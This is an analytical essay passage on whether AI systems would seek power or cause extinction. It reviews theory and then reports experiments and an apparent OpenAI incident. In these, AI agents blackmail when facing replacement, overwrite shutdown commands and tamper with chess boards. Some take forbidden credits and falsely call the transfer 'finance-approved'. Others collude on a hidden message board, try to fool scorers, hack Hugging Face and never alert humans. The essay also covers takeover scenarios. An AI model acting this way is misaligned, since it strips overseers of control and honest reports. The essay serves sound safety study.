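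The best solution is to specify what the agent's goal is about. Developers build AI systems to do things in the world, such as deliver parcels or design drugs. Counting sheep doesn't help deliver parcels, however many ways there are to do it, but staying switched on does. This convincingly explains why a working system might resist shutdown and ignore Dreamland. However, the explanation relies on the goals developers are likely to produce, rather than on most possible goals. Once we assume that much about an AI's goals, we also have to consider the developers' attempts to make it care about people.

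The third challenge, *motivational inertness*, concerns the rearranging of rewards. An agent acts on the values it has, so if it values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less, it will shut itself down, even if it wouldn't under many rearrangements of those values. The theorem is relevant to its behaviour only if it could easily have ended up with one of those other sets of values. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Given how people learn values, he thinks it isn't plausible that he could easily have had these numbers the other way round. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options would greatly increase the number of wicked rearrangements, but it wouldn't make him any more likely to commit any of these crimes.

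Defenders can answer that training shapes an agent's values only in the situations that come up during training, and a real opportunity to take over a country presumably won't be one of them. They might say we know so little about the agent's values in such situations that we can treat every arrangement of rewards as equally likely. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) extends Turner's approach to trained agents. But learners don't fill the gaps in their experience at random. A child who has learned not to hit her classmates doesn't need a separate lesson about not hitting bus drivers. Even the system that kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone was following a recognisable pattern from its training.

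Thorstad's challenge therefore weakens the step from "most rearrangements" to "probably". He also makes a more optimistic claim, that a superintelligent system would need far less than perfect moral learning to see that switching itself off is better than disempowering humanity. His evidence for this is thinner. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best, to imagine it was a superintelligence that had to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons, though a model can give such reasons without acting on them. On the burden of proof, Tarsney argues that even a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

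### What an agent with random desires would do

Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligence, which he calls Sia, gets her desires by a random draw from all possible desires, and asks what a rational Sia would do. In a single decision, however complicated, she is as likely to prefer any one option to another as the reverse. For example, she is as likely to prefer dancing the Macarena to seizing a power station as the other way around.

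Decisions with three or more options, or with several stages, do produce some biases. Under certain assumptions about how Sia's desires are drawn, she is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance and acts that give her more choices later. In many decisions, she is also more likely to keep her desires than to change them. Gallow found no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources.

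The bias towards more choices comes from the same kind of counting as in the doors example. Suppose Sia is offered a prize each day for ten days, and the game ends when she takes one. If she is certain to take the last prize when she gets that far, she has ten possible plans, and nine of them begin with waiting. If she is equally likely to follow any of the ten, she has a 90 percent chance of waiting on the first day.

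A bias towards having more choices is different from a bias towards staying alive. Gallow changes the game so that each day Sia, a hypothetical AI, can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death and the same choice again if she survives. Most of her plans now start with Russian roulette. It's also unclear whether killing everyone would give her more choices, since dealing with other agents tends to involve making decisions. Trying to kill everyone might also leave a lot to chance, because nobody can be sure how people would respond.

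One reader of Gallow's draft proposed a very long task in which an agent can improve its technology early on and so do more with every later step. The reader thought most agents with random desires would begin by improving their technology. Gallow replied that two biases apply here. More plans may begin with gaining power, but those plans may also leave more to chance, and he didn't know which bias would be stronger. The reader then objected that Gallow's even odds apply to complete plans, whereas the thesis is about how plans begin. Any one plan that starts with improving technology may be no more likely to be best than any one plan that doesn't, but nearly all the best plans could still start that way.

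The objection is right that even odds between complete plans don't settle how Sia would begin. The reader's example also resembles a pattern engineers recognise, in which a factory that first spends a month improving its tools may produce more in the following year. Whether this holds for an AI depends on its situation, including how long it has and how well the tools work, which can't be inferred from random desires alone. Sharadin (2024) is more dismissive than Gallow. He examines two accounts of what it means to promote a goal and argues that each undermines the frightening conclusions people draw from instrumental convergence.

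### Would it protect its goals?

Goal preservation matters more than most items on Bostrom's list, because a machine that didn't resist having its goals changed would be much easier to correct. Häggström also relies on goal preservation when he replies to Müller and Cannon that a paperclip maximiser would judge any new goal by how many paperclips adopting it would lead to.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) argues that an agent can abandon its goals and still be perfectly means-rational, that is, adopt suitable means to its ends. The instrumental convergence thesis concerns only this kind of rationality, not ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Suppose that on Monday night a machine gives up its goal of making paperclips, and on Tuesday it makes none. While it had the goal, it hadn't yet failed to pursue it, and by Tuesday it no longer has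 the goal. So there seems to be no moment at which the machine falls short of its own aims.

The obvious objection is that the machine makes its mistake on Monday, when it still wants paperclips and can foresee that giving up the goal will mean fewer of them. Keeping the goal is a means to having paperclips on Tuesday, just as maintaining the factory roof is. A defender of the timing argument can reply that a goal is a special kind of means, because the machine is left with an unmet goal if the roof falls in but not if it loses the goal itself. But we judge whether a choice is a sensible means to an end by what the agent wanted and expected when it chose, and the machine still wanted paperclips on Monday night.

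The disagreement is partly about what kind of goal the machine has. One machine might assess the whole future by the goal it has today. It would add up Tuesday's and Wednesday's paperclips and protect the goal that produces them. Another might assess each day by whatever goal it has on that day, so it would lose nothing by changing goals and would readily switch to a very easy one. Both designs are consistent, and means-rationality doesn't favour either. The timing argument is stronger against the claim that *every* rational agent must protect its goals than against the claim that a paperclip maximiser would. The paper argues only that abandoning a goal needn't be irrational, and doesn't predict that real systems will do so.

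Gallow's approach suggests that goal preservation is fairly common, though far from certain. Suppose that if Sia keeps her desires, she can later choose between two outcomes, and if she changes them, she gets a third outcome. If each outcome has an independent random value to her, the third is the best one time in three. She therefore keeps her desires two-thirds of the time, because keeping them gives her more outcomes to choose from.

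### When almost everything is within reach

Tarsney, replying to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper, defends what he calls a grain of truth in the thesis. He treats each position an agent might be in as a set of *lotteries*, each of which assigns a probability to every possible outcome. If one position offers every lottery that another offers, plus others, an agent with randomly generated final goals is more likely than not to choose the larger set. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, as a big increase in money or computing might, the agent is virtually certain to choose it. Survival usually counts as a gain in power on this account, because a living agent can nearly always produce the same results as its death by doing nothing.

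In real choices, one option rarely offers everything the others do and more. Tarsney therefore tries looser ways of comparing positions, and proves that none can rank every pair and still predict what random agents will choose. His proof uses a choice between two kinds of influence. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent can either rule out one and leave the other nine equally likely, or make one three times as likely as each of the others.

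Which position is better depends on how many of the outcomes the agent likes. If it thinks nine outcomes are perfect and one is worthless, ruling out the bad one guarantees a perfect result, while tripling the chance of a good one leaves a one-in-twelve chance of the bad one. If it thinks one outcome is perfect and nine are worthless, tripling the chance of the good one gives it a one-in-four chance of getting it, compared with one in nine if it rules out a bad one. We can't say which position gives an agent more of the power it wants without knowing which kind of agent it is.

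The difficulty largely disappears when an agent can gain absolute power. An agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty can do at least as well as it could in any other position, whatever its goals, and Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. The thesis should therefore predict more about an AI that has a good chance of controlling almost everything than about one with ordinary influence. Even so, an agent might lack sufficient reason to seize power if it already expects to do very well without it, or if the attempt would require giving up too much.

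A simple calculation shows how much these exceptions matter. Suppose an agent values complete control at 1, a failed takeover attempt at 0, and leaving people in charge at u. It will try to take over only if its chance of success is greater than u. For an AI that mostly wants to answer its users' questions well, u might be 0.95, so it would need a better than 95 percent chance. A paperclip maximiser with one ordinary factory makes almost nothing compared with what it could make from the whole solar system, so its u might be 0.0001, and a one in a thousand chance would be enough.

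An AI might also be averse to seizing power in itself, even when power would serve its other goals. Tarsney thinks that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, we should consider this aversion no more likely than an attraction to power, so the two would roughly cancel out. But developers try to train the aversion into their systems, and theorems about random goals can't show whether that training works.

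An AI's chance of successfully seizing power depends on its rivals. Tarsney contrasts an AI that could realistically gain near-absolute power with AIs in a world much like ours, where even the strongest have powerful rivals and seeking more power is dangerous. He concludes that in such a world, knowing that power is useful for most goals may help us relatively little in predicting what any of these AIs would do.

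## Have real AI systems sought power or resources nobody gave them?

We can't learn from theorems about random goals how the AI systems that companies build will behave, but we can now observe some of those systems. AI agents run commands on computers, move budgets between accounts and write to each other, so an agent can try to take more access than its user gave it if that would help it do better. Several have tried, though it is harder to say why. An agent that disables its own off switch might be pursuing a long-term goal that requires it to stay on. It might also just be finishing its current task, or have misunderstood its instructions. The reason matters because the extinction argument is mainly about agents with long-term goals.

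### Does training by reward encourage it?

Reinforcement learning is an obvious possible cause of such behaviour, because it trains a model directly to get results. In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues built a benchmark called InstrumentalEval to test whether models trained this way are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its 76 tasks give a model opportunities to evade shutdown, copy itself, hack a computer, hide unwanted behaviour or feign agreement with its developers.

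*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used the benchmark to follow OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small model whose developers have released copies saved at many stages of training. Another AI model judged whether each answer contained instrumental reasoning, such as an argument for avoiding shutdown. The copy that had only learned to imitate good answers produced such reasoning on 19 of the 76 tasks. After a stage that teaches the model to favour better answers over worse ones, the number rose to 29. It peaked at 35 about two hundred steps into reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, then fell to 9 by the end.

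The later training would seem to make models more dangerous if the starting point were compared with step 200, but safer if it were compared with the finished model. Neither conclusion would be very secure. Between the start and the end, the model stopped giving instrumental answers on 13 tasks and began giving them on 3. A second judge agreed with the first on only 69 percent of answers on average, and on 55 percent near the peak. The benchmark also measures only what a model writes, and a model can write an escape plan without being disposed to carry it out. Still, the study is evidence against the idea that more reinforcement learning steadily increases power-seeking, at least in this kind of model. Preliminary results from a larger version also show a fall, from 35.5 percent to 22.4 percent.

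### Cornered models

Other experiments let models act, usually in difficult situations. In Anthropic's 2025 study "Agentic Misalignment", models worked as agents inside fictional companies, and some of them faced replacement. Some models resorted to extortion or leaked information. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) points out that the models' behaviour also changed when the experimenters altered how strongly the models believed they were being tested.

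*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes two more experiments of this sort. In one, agents playing chess against a very strong program occasionally altered the board in their favour, especially after hearing that they couldn't win by normal play. In the other, models working through a series of maths problems received an instruction to shut themselves down. They sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to.

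The shutdown result resembles Russell's coffee robot, but Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda re-examined it in July 2025 and found that ambiguous instructions could explain much of the behaviour. A model told both to finish the problems and to shut down has to guess which instruction matters more. If clearer wording removes most of the resistance, most of it probably came from a model trying to finish its maths. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, likewise sees no survival instinct in such experiments and attributes the behaviour to goals combined with tools and awareness of the situation, which is what the instrumental convergence thesis predicts.

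*Lessons from a Chimp* compares research on AI "scheming" with the quest for ape language. In the 1970s several teams taught chimpanzees to sign, and critics later attributed much of the apparent language to imitation and hopeful interpretation. Research on scheming runs a similar risk. When an experimenter writes a story in which the villainous move is the obvious next step, a model trained on a great deal of fiction can supply it. It is then hard to know whether the model would act the same way in real use or was just playing the part.

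I think the contrived tests still have value. They show that models can do these things, and a model with millions of users will eventually be used in some strange situations. But we can't infer from them how often a model would behave this way in ordinary work.

### Ordinary work with a forbidden shortcut

To measure that, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave ten models seven office-like computing jobs. In one, the agent has to keep a cloud service from slowing down when its budget runs short. It can scale the service back and ask for an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. The agent comes across the forbidden option while looking through files and tools, and nothing in the prompt suggests it.

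The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent. Each job came in eight versions, and every version had 210 runs.

| Version of the job | Runs in which the agent took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, honest route open | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, with vague rules | 14 |
| The same, with success described as critical | 4 |
| Success critical and the stakes existential | 3 |
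| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, honest route blocked | 37 |

Dramatic language made no difference to how often the models took power or resources they hadn't been given, which suggests they weren't just playing a part in a story. They did it much more often when it helped with their task. Vague rules explain some of the behaviour, but it increased most when the rules were clear and the agents couldn't finish the job honestly. Even then, most agents left the job unfinished. When each was 500 credits short, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the problem and stopped.

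In most cases confirmed on review, the agent had tried the official route first. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of strategic planning against users, but some agents misdescribed what they had done, and one called an unauthorised transfer "finance-approved". In a small follow-up with two Gemini models, which had produced 57 of the 86 cases, the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 blocked runs. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4, as did giving them an approved way to report that the job was stuck.

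Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, also found low rates. They made seven models the administrators of a computer system and looked for attempts to gain resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what the job required. For example, an agent might quietly give itself extra privileges while setting up a user's account as requested. In some runs, the agent was told that it would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70 percent of its tests. After correcting for judges that over-reported power-seeking, they estimated rates of 0 to about 5 percent per model over 2,800 tasks. Gaming the tests and resisting changes to goals were more pronounced problems.

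These jobs were short, and no real company stood to lose anything. A low rate is also less reassuring when a developer runs tens of thousands of agents, as OpenAI was in July 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into software through one specified flaw. The company had switched off some of its usual safeguards to find out how much its models could do. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public one. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says no model has solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. Some of these are probably impossible.

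METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed account of what the agents did. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, sent two staff members to OpenAI, along with a researcher from Redwood Research. They found that agents stuck on impossible tasks had looked for ways to cheat. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but some noticed traces of the others in a shared software service and began leaving messages there. About 1,200 agents eventually used the service as a message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files.

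Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. As far as METR could tell, they could have submitted these answers and received full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they expected the scorer to check the record of their work and fail them for cheating. OpenAI had set up no such check, but the agents spent the next few days looking for ways to fool one.

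The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that project. About 700 agents took part, looking on the company's servers for clues to how the scorer worked. They gained administrator-level access to part of its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the last significant intrusion.

### What the agents were after

According to METR, the instructions clearly limited agents to the specified flaw, and many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." They understood what OpenAI wanted them to do, although they had misunderstood how it would score them. This evidence contradicts an early Fortune article (2026) that said the AI "didn't know it was hacking", though not the article's further claim that it was just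 completing a task.

The second half holds up better, provided that "completing a task" means getting a passing score. METR had AI tools classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The tools classified 97 as looking for information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. Understanding the scorer was the main aim for about 60 percent, and finding solutions or records for about 30 percent. OpenAI's technical report emphasizes the search for solutions more. The two aims are hard to separate, and METR didn't have time to check the classifications carefully. For much of its analysis, it also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation.

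On either account, the agents wanted to pass a test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which is fair, since a stolen answer doesn't show how skilled a model is. But the agents also pursued resources nobody had given them. Of the 100 agents, 66 showed a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure. Agents took over computing capacity belonging to an outside customer and obtained administrator rights over an internal OpenAI service. They often had only a vague idea of how a gain would help, and hoped it would be useful to somebody on the board. Agents on many different tasks sought the same things, which makes this a real case of instrumental convergence.

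Survival, the first item on most lists of instrumental goals, mattered less to these agents. Some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, or end their runs, because the results might help the others. One that still had a large budget decided that its own prospects were already poor and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." Survival is an instrumental goal because it helps an agent achieve its other goals, so an agent that can't achieve them anyway has no instrumental reason to keep running.

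One agent refused to take part in the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because it would have been social engineering. Such objections rarely changed what the group did. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. Most of the deception it found was aimed at automated checks, and it saw only rare, weak signs that agents were trying to hide from people.

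OpenAI traced some of this behaviour to training. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website had no setting for it. The agent took control of the machine to change the time, and the training process rewarded it. OpenAI found that various kinds of cheating and out-of-bounds probing of the surrounding systems increased during the training runs behind the attack. By contrast, OLMo's instrumental answers had become rarer by the end of its training. The difference may be that OpenAI's agents had real tools to misuse and sometimes earned rewards for misusing them.

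### From a test score to power over people

OpenAI's agents knew that the break-in was outside their task, and most of those on the board joined anyway. What they did was close to robbing a bank, which Thorstad wouldn't do even if he could get away with it. This weakens the hope that a model which understands ordinary moral rules will reliably follow them when it has a job to finish.

The incident is much weaker evidence that the agents would try to rule anybody. The agent that coordinated much of the cheating seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face once others found no connection between the company's systems and its own task, although its run may have ended. An agent with a long-term plan for power would have had reason to keep its access. But the group's work outlasted individual agents, some of which passed their notes to successors. METR's inquiry didn't cover whether the agents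 would have done more serious harm in other circumstances.

Impossible tasks can give an agent more reason to take over. In the earlier calculation, an agent tries to take over only if its chance of success is greater than u, the value it places on leaving people in charge. An agent that expects to fail by honest means has a u close to zero, so even a small chance of success makes the attempt look worthwhile if it has no other reason to hold back. The office experiment showed the same pattern on a small scale: shortcuts were about nine times as common when the honest route was blocked. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93 percent came from the set that no model had solved. Giving agents an acceptable way to report failure would remove some of this pressure, but it wouldn't help with a goal that required control over people.

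OpenAI also found that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it tested them with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. A drop that large suggests a habit that depends heavily on the setting. It doesn't rule out a hidden ambition, because a model with one might also behave better when it seemed to be dealing with real users.

Similar incidents have happened at other times and at other companies. METR notes that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards, and cites an incident report from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. OpenAI says its agents began leaving each other notes during training in May, when one asked for a file that it needed for its task but couldn't reach. The next day, another agent that needed the same file used a stranger's publicly exposed access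 token to look for it on Hugging Face. Neither agent needed a long-term goal to act this way, because being unable to finish its task with what it had was reason enough.

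## Could an AI that took control kill everyone, and would it?

OpenAI's agents broke into one company's servers to pass a test. Taking control of the world would be vastly harder, and wouldn't by itself make humanity extinct. The AI would also have to be able to kill everyone, and have either a reason to do it or too little reason to avoid it.

The extinction argument is about what a later, stronger AI could do. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, cited in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), judged that today's AI can't cause humanity to lose control. Doing so would take much better long-term planning, more skill at hiding and at resisting shutdown, and more access to real-world systems.

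### RAND's attempt to show that it can't be done

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research organisation RAND, worried more about pandemics and nuclear war than about AI. With an engineer and a mathematician, he set out to test the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. The team reasoned that people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try to, and that they didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

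The team looked at nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the planet, and judged nuclear war the least likely to cause extinction. Even if an AI could launch all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, the catastrophe would leave survivors, because it would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs and the fallout couldn't contaminate all the usable farmland.

The results for disease and heating were less comforting. RAND published its report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2025, and The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes its conclusions. The team couldn't determine whether an AI-made pandemic was a likely extinction risk, but couldn't rule it out. It called deliberate heating "a true extinction threat" that could disprove its own hypothesis, though it was unclear what AI would contribute.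 The project set out to show that extinction was impossible, but concluded that it would be very hard to bring about.

Killing everyone would be hard. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

| Share of humanity killed | Survivors, out of 8.3 billion |
|---|---|
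| 99% | 83 million |
| 99.99% | 830,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,300 |
| 99.99999% | 830 |

The death toll barely changes from one row to the next, but only the last row leaves fewer survivors than Vermeer's threshold. If a disease killed everyone it infected but one person in a hundred escaped infection, 83 million people would survive. RAND's main doubt about the pandemic scenario was that communities would cut themselves off once they saw what was happening, and the AI would then have to hunt them down. *Extinction of the human species*, a survey of possible causes, says that to cause extinction, any catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment people live in, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

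The table considers only a single attack, and people who survived one wouldn't necessarily be safe. RAND's report warns that a small, weakened population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, and that a capable enemy might use several methods together.

According to RAND, an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
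- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and don't notice what it is doing;
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers.

Power stations and data centres need people to repair them, so an AI that killed its maintainers too early would soon shut down. Samuel Butler described this protection, but robots good enough to run a power grid would remove it.

Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. But he also says that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident.

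### Does the list of methods matter?

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that RAND gives no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods people already know about. To work out the options of something far cleverer than you, you would have to be about as clever yourself.

The Observatory's second objection is better. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940, German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and a country of nine million surrendered. An AI could likewise take control by frightening, misleading or paying people, and if it later wanted them dead, it could take as long as it liked and use any means. On this view, RAND studied the wrong stage, because it asked how an AI could exterminate humanity while people were still free to resist.

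A commenter on the reply defends RAND, arguing that even a superhuman AI has a limited set of tools and that critics who think RAND's list is too short should name something that belongs on it. That is a fair demand when deciding which laboratories need better security. It is less fair as a test of whether the danger exists, since nobody in 1825 could have named the weapons of 1945. The Rotterdam example also has a weakness. It shows that a country can surrender after very few deaths, but most of the Dutch survived the occupation. Taking control would make it much easier for an AI to kill everyone, but would not by itself make that likely.

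### The case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think the method matters much. In their 2025 book, they claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Kraus (2025) sets out their reasoning in a review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

The extinction argument begins with the fact that developers can't read a trained system's goals from its numbers. Training a mind to succeed also trains it to want things, in the unemotional sense in which a chess program "wants" to win, but not necessarily the things its trainers intended. Evolution favoured ancestors who ate well enough to have children, and their descendants crave ice cream now that it exists. Similarly, an AI that learned to be helpful in training could turn out to want something strange once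 it had new options. If it were also far more capable than all of humanity, it would pursue that goal efficiently and see little reason to keep people alive.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares the resulting conflict to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. The horsemen couldn't have predicted what would kill them, but they would have died anyway. Adler's review explains that the book separates predictions that are hard to make from those that are easy. Nobody can predict which moves the chess program Stockfish will make against you, but it is easy to predict that you will lose. Yudkowsky and Soares also tell one detailed story, about an AI called Sable that steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic, becomes superintelligent and covers the Earth with power plants. They offer it as an illustration, and their argument doesn't depend on its details.

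The chess comparison assumes that both sides start with the same pieces. If Stockfish had only its king and pawns against a full set, a competent amateur would beat it. Kraus argues more generally that intelligence isn't the same as power. A new AI would start with whatever access its owners had given it, in a world where people control the buildings, electricity and weapons. It might also need slow physical experiments to invent anything decisive. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it would learn more from existing data than we do, and would use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. That might greatly speed up the work, but nobody knows by how much.

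Sable's rise also depends on human carelessness. Its makers do no real safety testing, and intelligence agencies blame human hackers for its cyberattacks. Kraus finds this implausible, and an incident in July 2026 partly supports him. OpenAI worked out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, although it noticed them only after the main intrusions were over.

The same incident counts against another of his suggestions, that an AI bent on takeover might have to get past billions of other capable AI agents. Yudkowsky and Soares think those agents would side with each other. OpenAI's agents mostly did side with each other, and METR found none that alerted a human. Most of them were copies of one model, so it is hard to say how agents from rival companies would behave. But anyone counting on other AI systems for protection needs those systems to be willing to report other AIs.

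Kraus is most sceptical of the sharp line the book draws between AI that is weak enough to study safely and AI that is strong enough to kill everyone. If capability jumps across that line, methods that worked on weaker systems may fail the first time they matter, much as a spacecraft can pass every test on Earth and fail near Mars. If capability rises in small steps, engineers can use each generation to correct mistakes and help make the next one safe. The book doesn't establish which will happen. Its argument that a hostile superintelligence would defeat humanity is much stronger than its argument that we will be unprepared for one.

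### Who would intend the deaths?

An AI could also be involved in killing everyone without having decided to do so. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) classify scenarios of *omnicide*, the killing of all or almost all humans, by who intends it: nobody, states, institutions, individuals or the AI itself. When a scenario fits more than one category, they put it in the first one that applies, in that order.

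In the scenario where nobody intends it, robots gain legal rights, do most of the work and become most of the voters and customers. Farmland becomes worth more under solar panels than under crops. People protest, but they have little money and few votes, and most of those who remain starve or die from other side effects of an economy that no longer serves them. (The next section considers whether people could lose control this gradually.)

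This seems to contradict RAND's finding that extinction is implausible unless somebody is trying to cause it, but that finding depends partly on people being able to intervene. RAND reasoned that nobody could accidentally heat the planet enough to kill everyone, because the project would have to be hidden from people who would otherwise stop it. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, humans have lost control and can't stop what they see happening, so ordinary industry could cause that heating without a secret plot.

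In the state scenario, governments go to war with fleets of drones that follow fixed rules about when to retaliate. Each side's response triggers another from the other side, and the drones keep fighting while the people who sent them die. In the institutional scenario, robotics companies are at war with governments, and one company releases a disease while keeping the vaccine for its own staff. The company hopes to bargain, but the negotiations fail and most people die. Critch and Tsimerman count this as intentional because the company meant to kill some people, just as a bomber who kills more people than he planned is still a murderer. Their fourth category covers individuals, and its scenario involves a small group of people who want humanity gone, some of them as punishment for past atrocities, and who have AI assistants. Sable belongs in the last category, where the intent is the AI's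 own.

The taxonomy is useful because a remedy for one case may do nothing for another. An AI that obeys its owner perfectly protects against Sable, but the fourth group could use it as a weapon. The stories are weaker as evidence of extinction in the strict sense, since the war kills "almost all" humans and the disease and the famine each kill "most". RAND found that going from killing almost everyone to killing everyone would be very hard.

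### Four things to prove

An argument that AI could kill everyone has to support each step from a capable machine to extinction, and it is easy to prove one step and assume the rest. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) borrows an approach from engineers, who study how a failure spreads and which barriers might stop it. In the paper's outline, a dangerous process has to affect the real world, spread widely, escape every attempt to stop it and cause a catastrophe from which people can't recover, and each of these steps needs its own evidence.

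Their sequence separates four claims. An AI may have a dangerous *capability*, such as skill at breaking into computers. It has *influence* only if it can use that skill on something important. *Prevention* fails if nobody stops the AI in time. The *final outcome* still depends on whether people survive and recover. The attack on Hugging Face is good evidence for the first claim and some evidence for the second, since the agents reached a real company's production systems. Prevention failed for several days and then worked. The attack isn't evidence about whether humanity could survive a much larger failure.

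Sienicki and Sienicki also describe a gap between what AI can do and what people can control:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI is the capability of AI systems at time t, and C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments and others to understand, monitor and interrupt them. The gap widens if C_AI grows faster than C_control. The formula is less precise than it looks because, as the paper acknowledges, nobody has a common unit for the two quantities. A widening gap also doesn't prove that control has failed, since there may still be enough of it, and a gap that stays the same may already be too wide.

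### Why a ruling AI might kill people

Suppose prevention has failed and one or more AIs hold effectively all the power. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people, and he thinks it would kill them for two reasons.

One reason an AI might kill everyone is that people, and the living world they depend on, contain energy it could use. A common reply is that there is far more energy elsewhere, so the AI could leave the Earth alone and mine asteroids. Soares answers that an indifferent AI could do both, and would take any energy worth more than the effort of collecting it, including ours. It might also enclose the sun to capture its light, which would freeze the Earth even if the AI never attacked it.

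The other reason is that people who have built one superintelligence could build another. The second could rival the first even if humanity couldn't, and Soares thinks it would be easier for the first AI to get rid of people than to watch them forever.

Others point out that people haven't killed all the cows. Soares replies that cows are useful to us, but may stop being useful if laboratories learn to grow good meat. The number of horses fell steeply after the invention of the car. Many of the remaining horses are alive because some people like horses. An AI that liked people might keep us alive for the same reason, but Soares thinks making such an AI is the hard part.

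Paul Christiano, who warned in 2026 of an irreversible loss of control, wrote a long comment disagreeing with much of this. He thought a takeover was reasonably likely to kill billions of people, but he put the chance nearer 50 percent than 99 and ranked the causes differently, with war between AI systems first. An AI fighting an equal may grab land and energy from people because a few days' advantage could decide who wins. A fairly weak AI might also kill on a large scale, either to carry out a threat or because it had no better way to keep people defeated. A very strong AI could contain people with almost no effort, so the AI most likely to kill for its own safety may be one that only just managed to win.

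Christiano also thought that an AI might have a specific goal that left no room for people, such as turning the Earth into a giant data centre. He thought all of these possibilities were more likely than Soares's case, in which the AI doesn't care about us at all and kills us for our resources.

### The price of sparing humanity

Christiano's main argument is that an AI would give up very little by sparing humanity. He guessed that it would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. Most of that gain would come from speed, since building as fast as possible would wreck the climate. He guessed that keeping the Earth fit to live on would delay the AI by about a month.

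An AI that spreads through space may have billions of years ahead of it, so a month's delay would be a tiny loss. If we assume for simplicity that it can use its resources at a steady rate for ten billion years, it loses one part in 120 billion by waiting a month. The last column of the table applies the same fraction to the world economy, which Christiano's figures imply is worth about $100 trillion a year.

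| Delay | Share of resources lost | Same share of the world economy |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.3 trillionths | $27 a year |
| One month | 8 trillionths | $830 a year |
| One year | 100 trillionths | $10,000 a year |

The top of Christiano's range is a billionth, which for humanity as a whole would be $100,000 a year. People already spend far more than that on protecting wild places and honouring gods they don't believe in. If an AI cared about us even that much, the resources needed to let us live wouldn't stop it from doing so.

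The loss from delaying to protect people is tiny only for an AI that is patient and has no serious competitor. An AI that valued everything 1 percent less for each year it had to wait would lose about 0.08 percent of what it wanted by waiting a month, a hundred million times as much as the patient AI loses. On the table's scale, the loss rises from $830 to more than $80 billion. If two AI systems are racing for the same territory, the one that stops to protect people may lose most of what it could have had.

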